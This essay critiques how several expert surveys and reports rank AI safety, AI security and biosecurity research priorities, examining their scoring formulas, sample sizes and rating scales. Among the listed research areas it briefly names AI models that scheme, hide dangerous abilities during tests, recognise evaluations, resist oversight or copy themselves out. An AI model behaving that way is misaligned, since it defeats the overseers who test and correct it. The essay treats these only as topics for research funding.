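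The team invited 515 researchers, mainly first authors of papers it had picked as examples of work in each area. Between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area, a response rate of about 10%. Each respondent chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and could skip any area they didn't know well. This produced 546 assessments, about ten per respondent and five per area.

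Of the 43 respondents who described their background, about half were academics, and 84% gave machine learning or computer science as their main field. Only 7% gave public policy or governance.

### Importance, tractability and "promise"

Respondents rated importance by how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would greatly lower the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic damage. They rated tractability by how far they agreed that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges. Both scales ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

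O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings on each axis and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They multiplied because they thought an area should score well on both axes to deserve priority.

Multiplying scores makes sense when they measure the size of a problem and the share of it that a grant would solve, but an agreement scale measures neither. A respondent who is certain that some research would prevent an accident killing 200 people should tick "strongly agree", and so should one who is certain it would prevent human extinction. Both answers score 5, although the second benefit is about forty million times as large in lives saved.

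The ratings are perhaps better read as levels of confidence. If "strongly agree" meant a probability near 1 and "strongly disagree" a probability near 0, the product would be roughly the chance that both claims are true. The labels should then start at 0, because an area where progress is impossible has no promise, however important it is. With labels of 1 to 5, an area rated 5 for importance and 1 for tractability still gets 5 points.

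### The highest-scoring areas

The team ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each axis. These were the top five:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns (forecasting what new abilities appear as models grow) | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
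| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents based on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

O'Brien and colleagues count six of the top ten areas as evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and conclude that experts favour practical evaluation and monitoring over theory. The count depends partly on how they divided up the field. Cyber evaluations came fifth, and a heavily overlapping area, "quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities", came ninth. Combining the two would have left one fewer evaluation area in the top ten.

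Some respondents also raised drawbacks that affect neither score. One worried that research on emergence would help developers build more capable AI, which could cancel out the safety benefits. Hendrycks and Woodside had dealt with that problem by excluding such areas before rating any. In this survey, the concern appears only in the written comments, and research on emergence still ranked first. Respondents also noted that monitoring agents overlaps with surveillance, and they wanted funders to favour schemes outside direct government control.

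### Important areas where $10 million may not help

O'Brien and colleagues also list nine areas with an average importance of at least 4 and much lower tractability:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening (limiting who and what can reach a model's weights) | 4.75 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 1.57 |
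| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language-model reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| Preventing model self-exfiltration (stopping an AI from copying itself elsewhere) | 4.00 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 1.14 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
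| Iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones) | 4.00 | 3.22 | 0.78 |

Six of the nine concern security. For this kind of work, O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes that last two to five years and cost more than $10 million. That may be right, but the ratings don't establish it. A respondent who doubted that $10 million would help might have thought that the work needed $100 million or ten years, or that money wasn't the main obstacle because AI companies would have to change how they run their systems. The first two reasons support a larger or longer programme, while the third is a reason to expect little from one.

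### How a few answers change the order

All three people who rated the importance of emergence research gave it a 5. If one of them had chosen "neutral" (3), the average would have been 4.33 and the promise score 18.42 (4.33 × 4.25), placing the area sixth instead of first. A 4 from one of them would have moved it to third.

Many of the top-ranked areas had only a few raters. In an area with four ratings on each axis, changing one answer by one point moves the promise score by about 1. "Manage conflicts between different values" came tenth with 4.50 × 4.00 = 18. If one respondent had rated its importance one point higher, it would have scored 19 and come sixth. If one had rated it one point lower, it would have scored 17 and come joint fourteenth.

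Scores based on more raters are steadier but still imprecise. Sixteen people rated "detecting and addressing previously unmeasured or latent capabilities", which includes finding harmful abilities that a model conceals during tests. It came sixth, with a score of 18.59. The published variances imply a standard error of about 0.8 for that score, if errors on the two axes are independent. The usual 95% range is then roughly 17 to 20, and nearly all the scores from third to fifteenth place fall within it. This range also assumes that the raters were a random sample of experts, which they weren't.

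Changing the labels on the scale has less effect. Numbering the same five answers from 0 to 4 leaves the first eleven areas in their original order. The areas that move are those with uneven scores, such as mechanistic understanding, which tied for twelfth place in the published ranking. On the new labels it scores 4.00 × 2.50 = 10.00. Two areas with more even scores, "validating and applying interpretability methods" (10.13) and "evaluation methodology and metrics" (10.06), are now ahead of it. Its place under four methods is:

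| Method | Place of mechanistic understanding |
|---|---|
| Add the two averages | Joint 9th |
| Multiply them, with labels 1 to 5 | Joint 12th |
| Multiply them, with labels 0 to 4 | 14th |
| Require an average of at least 4 on both axes | Not on the list |

O'Brien and colleagues say they selected their 15 "most promising" areas using the last of these rules, but the published 15 are the areas with the highest promise scores. Two of them, mechanistic understanding (3.50) and "safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions" (3.86), fall short of 4 on tractability. Applying the rule as stated also gives 15 areas, but with "transparency, information asymmetries, and communication protocols" and "pluralistic value alignment" in place of those two.

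The mistake affects how a funder would treat mechanistic understanding, which appears both among the most promising areas and among the important areas where progress is hard. A funder with $10 million could reasonably read the first list as advice to support it and the second as advice to leave it to a funder with more money.

Averages can also hide disagreement among raters. Twelve people rated the tractability of "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", and their average was 3.33, near the middle of the 1 to 5 scale. The variance was 2.97, compared with 4.36 if half had chosen 1 and half 5, so several raters must have strongly agreed or disagreed that $10 million would help. The promise score leaves out this disagreement, which would matter to a funder willing to back a minority view.

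### The 29 areas without a score

O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas because they had two or fewer ratings on at least one axis. The team had contacted 45 more experts in February 2025 to fill such gaps, but still had to drop every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models.

The areas dropped from the survey's ranking include auditing mechanisms, evaluations of automated AI research, and methods for mitigating power concentration. Readers could easily mistake their missing scores for low ones. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration second among world problems, but a funder reading the survey's ranking wouldn't find the technical area closest to it.

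More replies might not have helped some of the dropped areas, because they address harms that don't meet the definition of severe harm. Software that wrongly stops benefit payments to thousands of families can do great damage without killing 100 people or costing $10 billion.

The gaps also affect a headline finding. O'Brien and colleagues report that every area in their multi-agent category, which covers risks from AI systems interacting with one another, ranked in the top 30 of 105. Only 76 areas have scores, so this means the top 40% rather than the top 29%.

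### Experts rating their own fields

Most of the people invited had published in the listed areas, and respondents chose which categories to rate. They knew the subject, but people tend to work on what they think matters, and some respondents would benefit if their field got more money. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own research. They hoped that asking everyone to rate areas within their expertise would at least make any bias more uniform.

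That would protect the order of the ranking only if people in every field were about equally generous. The results for deep-learning theory cast some doubt on this. Its four areas had three raters each, all of whom had chosen the category as matching their expertise, and the areas' average importance ratings ranged from 2.00 to 2.67. Three of them finished at the bottom of the ranking. This research may do little to prevent severe harm, or these raters may have been stricter than the three who gave emergence research only 5s. The team could have adjusted for strictness if every respondent had also rated the same few areas.

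Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or more on both axes, which O'Brien and colleagues call broad optimism and a strong signal for funders. That threshold is easy to meet, though, for people who each rated about ten areas in fields they had chosen. A respondent with a 30% chance of scoring any given area that highly would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent ratings.

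### Existing funding and the chance of adoption

The promise score has no separate factor for neglectedness. In principle it doesn't need one, because the tractability question asks what an extra $10 million would achieve, and a well-informed rater would mark down a field that already has plenty of money. (*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks areas by cost-effectiveness as well as importance, while *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers severity and leaves tractability aside.)

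But the respondents had no figures for current spending, and many researchers don't know how much money their field receives. Nobody rated existing funding either, which makes it hard to justify O'Brien and colleagues' conclusion that work on anticipating dangerous capabilities is "undercapitalized relative to its importance". Their direct evidence is that 5 of the 31 respondents who prioritised this work wrote that a lack of money for top talent was the main bottleneck. They also report that AI companies, non-profits and government institutes were already evaluating dangerous capabilities, and that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given $25 million in grants for benchmarks of AI agents.

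The two questions also don't cover whether anyone would use the results. Respondents rate importance on the assumption that someone implements the solutions, and they rate tractability only by progress on the research. Suppose a $10 million project would develop a security measure that prevents great harm when companies install it, but there's only a 10% chance that they will. Respondents could correctly give it 5 on both axes, although its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if adoption were certain.

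### Whether the broad pattern holds

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They had hoped for more than 53 respondents, and they describe the results as "directional" and as one piece of evidence among many. They also point out that the choice of $10 million and two years disadvantages slow or expensive research. They chose those terms to help funders with upcoming decisions.

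One way to test the defence is to keep only the areas with at least nine ratings on each axis. Of the 76 areas, 18 remain. These are the five highest and the three lowest:

| Research area | Promise | Place among the 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | 1 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 18.59 | 2 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 17.40 | 3 |
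| Evaluating the tools that AI agents can use | 15.99 | 4 |
| Studying misalignment in simplified models | 15.70 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (training a model on another AI's judgements) | 8.68 | 16 |
| Causal incentives (formal theory of what an AI has reason to do) | 8.41 | 17 |
| Control theory applied to AI safety | 8.04 | 18 |

Evaluation and monitoring still rank near the top and two formal approaches at the bottom, and the gap between them is far larger than one respondent could produce. A bias shared by most evaluation researchers could explain part of that gap. But a funder has much better grounds for preferring the evaluation of AI models to control theory than for preferring emergence research to cyber evaluations.

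The ratings are also getting old. O'Brien and colleagues noted that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had already raised new problems by the time the survey appeared. They would like to maintain a continuously updated version. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that weren't on the original list.

### The Singapore Consensus

A newer list comes from a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 for more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, government institutes and universities. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the organisers built the list from the International AI Safety Report and other recent work on research priorities. They then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken feedback from the steering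 committee and participants. The paper describes no vote or scoring.

The document groups technical research into four areas. Risk assessment means measuring what could go wrong, development means building systems that behave as intended, and control means monitoring systems and intervening once they are running. Societal resilience means preparing for failures and misuse that the other three don't prevent. It became a separate area in 2026 because incidents had increased.

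Some topics do get special emphasis. The summary calls three priorities "critical" in light of the previous year's developments:

- preventing and withstanding the growing misuse of AI
- making open-weight models safe (models that anyone can download and modify)
- evaluating and controlling AI that resists oversight

The Singapore Consensus doesn't rank these three, so it doesn't help a funder who can afford only one of them. A separate section lists urgent research directions under seven policy headings, such as cyber misuse and child safety, again without scores. The document mostly groups its priorities, with a short list of critical ones above the rest. Avoiding a full ranking probably helped people from competing companies and governments agree, since they can more easily accept an extra topic than a ruling that their own topic matters less.

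The document is still a useful check on the survey because it covers several topics that O'Brien and colleagues dropped for lack of raters. Its priorities include measuring how far AI is automating AI research and detecting AI-generated abuse images. The number of people who rated an area in early 2025 and its absence from the ranking were not good guides to what a larger group would call urgent a year later.

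The Singapore Consensus also shows why adoption matters. On child safety, Casper and Mindermann report that the science is fairly mature, and that the main obstacles are setting common standards and getting companies to use the tools. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, more research money would do less good than the promise score suggests, unless someone also persuades or requires developers to act.

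Some models now recognise when they are being tested, which makes evaluation results less trustworthy. Research on better tests is therefore more important, but each $10 million spent on it could achieve less. Respondents who gave evaluation methodology 4.20 for tractability in early 2025 might rate it differently now.

### Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical work in 21 areas, with individual grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. It marked eight areas with a star as favourites, marked three with a dagger to warn applicants of a high bar, and left the other ten unmarked. This amounts to an ordinal scale with three levels.

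Open Philanthropy did not score the areas for importance or tractability. It said that the list favoured areas its grant evaluators knew, and that it wasn't meant to be a list of the objectively most important research. This is a reasonable way for a funder to choose, since evaluators who know a field are better at telling good proposals from bad ones. But an area may be missing only because nobody on the staff could assess it.

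Some of the 21 areas have a rough counterpart in the survey:

| Open Philanthropy's area | Mark | Closest survey area | Survey rank (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control evaluations | Star | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | Joint 15th |
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Validating and applying interpretability methods | Joint 12th |
| Backdoors and other alignment stress tests | Star | Defending against poisoning and backdoors | Joint 35th |
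| Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment | Star | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 51st |
| Evaluating whether models can hide dangerous behaviours | None | Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 6th |
| Robust unlearning | None | Targeted modifications of model behaviour, including unlearning | 67th |
| More transparent architectures | Dagger | Changing pretraining to improve interpretability | 27th |

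The two lists agree fairly well on control and on applying interpretability, but the area with the best survey rank in the table has no star, while the area ranked 51st has one. This is partly because the pairs don't match exactly. The survey area on jailbreaks is about defending against inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules. In its detailed guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy (2025) prefers studies of inputs that accidentally set off harmful, goal-directed behaviour.

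The funder also had a different purpose. Its call was mainly about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, so it had no separate areas for the biological or cyber evaluations that did so well in the survey. Open Philanthropy had a separate call for work on capability evaluations.

Much of the selection took place at the level of projects. Open Philanthropy required applicants working on unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) to test their methods against an attacker with full access to the model's weights. Existing methods had failed badly enough that one passing this test would be a real advance. This pass-or-fail screen would exclude a weak project in a promising area and admit a strong project in an area that experts rate poorly on average. A single promise score for an area can't separate its strong projects from its weak ones.

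### Whether funders used the survey

Open Philanthropy closed its call on 15 April 2025, about a month before the survey came out, so the published ranking can't have influenced the call. There is no public sign that another funder has allocated money according to the promise scores. IAPS's *Expert Survey* summary addresses its recommendations to the US Congress and bodies such as the National Science Foundation, but names no funder that had adopted them.

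The clearest practical use so far is by the survey's publisher, the think tank IAPS. It cited the survey in a submission on the US government's 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan, as part of its case that the institute was well placed to recommend goals for federal research. This is not evidence that any government has changed its funding because of the survey.

*The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out the year's research questions for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and credits advice from experts in academia, industry and non-profits. Some of these experts may have answered or read the survey. Funders don't have to publish their reasons for awarding grants, so the survey's ranking may have influenced grants without any public record.

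## Ranking measures by effort: AI security and AI-enabled biology

The 2025 survey's score left out how much work each area was already getting and how hard it would be to apply the results. A team from the research institute RAND, the AI security company Irregular and several other organisations tried to include both in *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026. The team ranked projects such as writing a security standard or building tamper-proof hardware, first by importance and then by cost-effectiveness. Josh Dettman and colleagues had already ranked measures against AI-enabled biological threats by feasibility and impact.

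### From 60 ideas to a cost-effectiveness score

The AI security team recruited experts through professional networks and by approaching organisations in the field. It first interviewed five senior people from government, industry and non-profits, out of 30 it had invited, and listed 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, with seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects, and the team removed duplicates, leaving 68. Each participant rated the importance of these projects from 1 to 5 and could skip any.

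Seven other experts scored effort in separate interviews. Effort included financial cost, organisational complexity, the need for coordination and the difficulty of implementation. Each interview lasted about an hour, so an expert who scored all 68 projects had less than a minute for each.

Two researchers also searched public sources for existing work on each project over roughly the past five years. They counted an effort only if it was aimed specifically at the project and was large enough to make substantial progress, which excluded student projects and hackathon demonstrations. The team then combined the three figures:

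cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A hypothetical project with an importance of 40, an effort of 5 and three groups already working on it would score 40 / (5 × 4) = 2. If another group started work on it, the score would fall to 40 / (5 × 5) = 1.6.

The "+1" stands for the new project that a funder might set up. The team assumed that all efforts contribute equally, so a newcomer joining three others gets credit for a quarter of the benefit. But that is an average share, and a funder needs to know how much the newcomer would add. This could be nothing if the other three would finish the job anyway, or the whole benefit if the job needs four groups. The count also gives equal weight to a large company programme and a small non-profit project, and the team acknowledges that the count misses confidential work in industry and government.

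Before averaging the importance ratings, the team replaced them with new values that it based on the wording of the scoring guide:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value used | –10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

This avoids treating steps on a 1-to-5 scale as equal, and participants had at least read the descriptions behind the values. The drawback is that a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s.

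### The two top tens

These are the ten highest-scoring projects on each measure, before the team merged any of them:

| Place | By importance | Score | By cost-effectiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | Shared hub of AI security resources | 2.29 |
| 2 | Government intelligence sharing with AI companies | 46.75 | Protocols for assessing and auditing security | 1.74 |
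| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 1.27 |
| 4 | Confidential computing (hardware that protects code and model weights while in use) | 42.73 | Recommendations for responding to AI incidents | 1.00 |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | 41.00 | Risk management framework for AI agents | 0.84 |
| 6 | Public-private investment in security | 38.50 | Threat models of AI attacking its own host systems | 0.65 |
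| 7 | Organisations for sharing information and incident reports | 37.89 | Protocols for reporting incidents | 0.59 |
| 8 | Protocols for assessing and auditing security | 36.83 | Technical security standards | 0.54 |
| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 35.54 | Analysis of how AI's cyber abilities could affect society | 0.53 |
| 10 | Provable prevention of specific dangerous actions | 35.20 | Agreed terminology | 0.51 |

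Only the auditing protocols appear in both columns. The lists in the executive summary differ because the team merged three projects on sharing information and incident reports, then filled the gaps with runners-up. In those lists, information sharing and the risk management framework for agents appear twice, while auditing appears only under importance. On these scores auditing is the strongest all-round candidate, but a funder who read only the summary wouldn't learn that it came second on cost-effectiveness.

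Irregular sells red-teaming, security assessment and auditing, so two of the three most cost-effective projects could bring it business. The team disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured anyone with a financial interest. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, but the experts supplied the ratings. A funder might reasonably want a second opinion on those two projects, though none of this shows that the scores are biased.

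### Why shared tools lead one list and large projects the other

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* explains that the most cost-effective projects are foundational ones, such as shared resources and incident-response practices, which the field still lacks. The most important projects tend to need government action, large institutions or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out.

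The scores fit that explanation, but nobody can recompute one from its inputs, because the appendices give neither the effort scores nor the counts of existing efforts. They do give importance and cost-effectiveness, and dividing the first by the second recovers the number at the bottom of the formula:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
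| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | 3.8 |
| Auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |

The last figure could be between 1,700 and 2,850 because the published score has only two decimal places. Even so, confidential computing is about five times as important as the resource hub, while its divisor is over 400 times as large. The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore depends far more on effort and existing work than on importance. Readers can't tell how much of the gap in divisors comes from seven people's quick judgements of difficulty and how much from two researchers' counts.

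### First place on one person's answer

The hub's first place also depends on a single rater. Its published average and standard deviation fit only one set of twelve answers: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. With the team's values, these add up to 100 + 10 + 5 + 0 – 10 = 105, an average of 8.75. The person who chose 5 supplied 100 of the 105 points. If that person had chosen 4, the average would have been 1.25 and the cost-effectiveness score about 0.33. The hub would have dropped out of the top ten, since the project in eleventh place scored 0.48.

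In the same reconstruction, incident response, the analysis of effects on society, and agreed terminology each received exactly one 5. Each would also have left the top ten if that respondent had chosen 4. Four of the ten places therefore depend on a single answer each, which is a much more extreme version of the sensitivity in the 2025 survey. The team warns that its new values may amplify extreme ratings.

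They affect the importance list too:

| Project | Ratings | Ordinary average (1 to 5) | Average with the team's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence strategy | four 5s, two 4s, two 3s, one 2 | 4.00 | 46.89 |
| Confidential computing | four 5s, seven 4s | 4.36 | 42.73 |

Nobody rated confidential computing below 4, but it ranks behind the deterrence strategy because a larger share of the strategy's raters chose 5. This order is right if raters meant that a 5 is ten times as important as a 4. If some meant only slightly more important, confidential computing should probably come first.

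### Dividing by effort

Ranking projects by benefit divided by effort is sensible when there are enough small projects to use up the budget. Suppose a funder has 100 units of effort to spend. A small project does 10 units of good for 2 units of effort, a ratio of 5, and a large one does 200 units of good for 100 units of effort, a ratio of 2. If fifty small projects are available, the funder can do 500 units of good by funding them all, compared with 200 by funding the large one.

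But if there is only one small project, funding it first leaves 98 units of effort, which isn't enough for the large one. The funder does 10 units of good instead of 200. AI security may be closer to this second case. Once a good resource hub exists, a second adds little, and building more hubs can't substitute for a deterrence strategy.

Dividing by effort can favour small, quick projects over necessary large ones. The team partly avoided this by taking projects from both lists, and it called for long-term commitment to the hard projects alongside "near-term wins". This keeps large projects under consideration, but a funder still has to decide how much to set aside for them.

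The effort score also depends on who would do the work. The deterrence strategy has one effort score for two kinds of work. The first is research on which responses would suit which hostile acts, which the team says independent policy researchers could do. The second is getting the US government's departments to agree on a policy, which only senior officials can lead. A think tank with two spare researchers should compare only the research part with the resource hub and ignore how hard it is to get the Treasury and the Defense Department to agree.

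### Seven strategies against AI-enabled biological threats

Earlier reports on AI-enabled biological threats typically covered only one or a few countermeasures, which made the options hard to compare. The RAND working paper *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, September 2025) brought these options together. A journal published the study in January 2026 as *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*.

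Dettman and colleagues organised the options around the steps that someone would take to create a biological threat with AI. They judged each option by its projected feasibility and impact, and gave priority to seven strategies:

- model unlearning and other ways to remove information from models
- classifiers that filter the inputs and outputs of biological design tools (specialised AI for designing proteins, for example)
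- AI agents for biosecurity
- safety bug bounties, which pay people who find flaws
- enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment
- better biosurveillance and bioattribution (detecting outbreaks and tracing them to a source)
- screening of metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis

The seven strategies contain twelve individual mitigations, five of them in the first strategy, removing information from models. A funder who split a budget equally between strategies would give this one 14% of the money, compared with 42% if they split it equally between mitigations.

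The choice is also at odds with unlearning's low rank in the 2025 survey and with Open Philanthropy's poor opinion of existing methods. These views may be compatible, because unlearning could stop a novice who uses a model through a company's website and still fail against a specialist who can retrain the model. A feasibility rating needs to specify which of these users the measure has to stop.

### Feasible for whom, and at whose cost

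A measure can be feasible and still take a great deal of work, such as checking every laboratory that buys a certain machine. Existing work could also raise a measure's feasibility rating but lower its score in the AI security formula. For example, enforcing existing rules on dangerous materials may look more feasible than inventing a new safeguard, but the formula lowers a project's score for each existing effort.

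A measure's feasibility also depends on who would carry it out. An AI developer can remove information from its own model, but can't order a DNA manufacturer to screen customers. A government can require that screening, but would have to persuade or compel a private company to retrain a model. The seven strategies involve developers, DNA manufacturers, health agencies and law enforcement, so no single reader can carry out the whole list. Each would do better with its own ranking of the measures within its power.

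Some measures burden people who don't carry them out. A later RAND study, titled *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recommends protecting some biological tools and datasets. Steph Guerra, the molecular biologist who led the study, is more concerned about open datasets than about those that companies already keep private. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that restricting public data could slow scientific progress. Guerra suggests tiers of access so that legitimate scientists can still use the most sensitive data.

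Suppose a university could put a dataset behind an approval process in a week, and 5,000 researchers would then each wait a month for access. The measure would be low effort by the AI security team's definition, because it is easy to implement. The burden on the researchers would be far larger, and someone would have to ask them about it.

### Measures that work together

Both studies rank measures that depend on one another. Dettman and colleagues want readers to develop their seven strategies into "a strong layered defense", and Guerra told Axios that the threat calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". Some of the nine measures in her study limit access to information, and others make materials harder to get, detect misuse or deter attackers.

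There are forecasts for one such combination. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimates were:

| Situation | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
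| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

Experts estimate that the two safeguards together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds. These estimates are opinions about a hypothetical world, and the same experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the source of these figures, reports that AI had already matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which the median respondent hadn't expected until after 2030. Even if the 0.85 points are right, ranking the two safeguards requires dividing those points between them, and the right division depends on how the safeguards interact.

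They could interact in two quite different ways. If an attacker needs both AI advice and synthetic DNA, the safeguards are successive barriers, and either can stop the attack. If an attacker can use either a company's protected model or one downloaded from the internet, safeguards on the two models close alternative routes, and an attacker who fails with one can try the other. Suppose that each safeguard works 80% of the time, independently of the other, against 100 attempted attacks:

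| Safeguards in place | Attacks stopped: successive barriers | Attacks stopped: alternative routes |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 80 | 0 |
| Second only | 80 | 0 |
| Both | 96 | 64 |

When safeguards act as successive barriers, a rater who scores each one alone gives it 80, but the second one added stops only 16 more attacks. When they block alternative routes, each scores zero alone, so both would rank at the bottom, even though together they stop 64 attacks.

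Safeguards may also fail together. Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems* that when the benefits of different measures are uncertain but correlated, funding them in ranked order does not reduce risk the most. Suppose filters A and B each stop 80% of attacks but use the same detection method, so any attack that beats A also beats B. Measure C works differently and stops only 60%. A ranked list puts C last, so a funder who can afford two measures buys A and B, which together still stop only 80%. Buying A and C would stop 92%, because C catches 60% of the attacks that get past A.

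This matters for the twelve biological mitigations. If one retraining method could defeat all five ways of removing information from a model, the five would provide little more than one layer of defence.

In *AI Security Priorities*, a cheap project depends on an expensive one. The risk management framework for AI agents scores 0.84 on cost-effectiveness, while permission frameworks, which control what agents may do, score 0.03. Yet the team holds that limits on an agent's authority need technical enforcement, such as permission controls, and not just policy statements. An organisation that adopted only the risk management framework would have written limits that its agents could exceed. Part of the framework's estimated benefit therefore depends on progress with permissions, so a funder should estimate the cost-effectiveness of the two together.

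Cox recommends choosing a whole portfolio instead of ranking its parts, but twelve mitigations can form 4,095 combinations, and no panel could rate them all. A funder could instead choose one measure, rescore the rest as if it were in place, and repeat. This works reasonably well for successive barriers, because the second barrier's score would fall from 80 to 16 and a different measure might overtake it. It doesn't work for alternative routes, because each safeguard would score zero on its own and the funder would never choose either.

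For those cases, raters have to score a few complete packages of measures, and designing the packages requires knowing which measures depend on one another. RAND and Helena, a non-profit organisation, held a workshop for 22 participants in January 2026 that produced some of this information. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes how small teams at the workshop developed mitigation strategies and identified what each would depend on, how it could fail and who would be responsible for it. A funder could use the teams' work to put together three or four affordable packages, then ask experts how much each would reduce the risk.

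## The 2026 Delphi study: ranking 24 AI risks by severity

Judging how far a package of measures would reduce a risk requires some idea of how large the risk is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues, reports expert estimates of the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel of 272 experts was about five times as large as the one that rated research areas in 2025. The experts also judged who is exposed to each risk and who should act, but the ranking is based only on severity.

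### Three rounds of questions

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Repeating the questions helps remove disagreements that arise only because people understood a question differently. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the rest.

Saeri and colleagues held three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds they showed the panel histograms of the answers, the written comments, and summaries written with help from a language model. They also started each later round with the expert's earlier answers already filled in, which saved time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it. 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

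The panel came from 37 countries and from universities, companies, governments and civil society. Each member had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into groups.

Experts rated the severity only of risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Even the smallest group was much larger than the three to five people behind many of the scores in the 2025 survey, so one person's answer has little effect on a risk's rating.

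### From negligible to catastrophic

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. One expert rating unfair discrimination, for example, put 70 points on "substantial" and 30 on "severe". Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

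The scale defined each level for ten areas of harm. These are the definitions for three of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
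| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

The columns aren't very consistent with each other. If "casualties" means deaths, one death corresponds to about $1 million at the top of level 3, $10,000 at the top of level 4, and $100,000 at the bottom of level 5. Some government bodies will pay over $1 million to save a life. At that rate, a loss of $100 billion is comparable to 100,000 deaths, which is only level 4 in the physical column.

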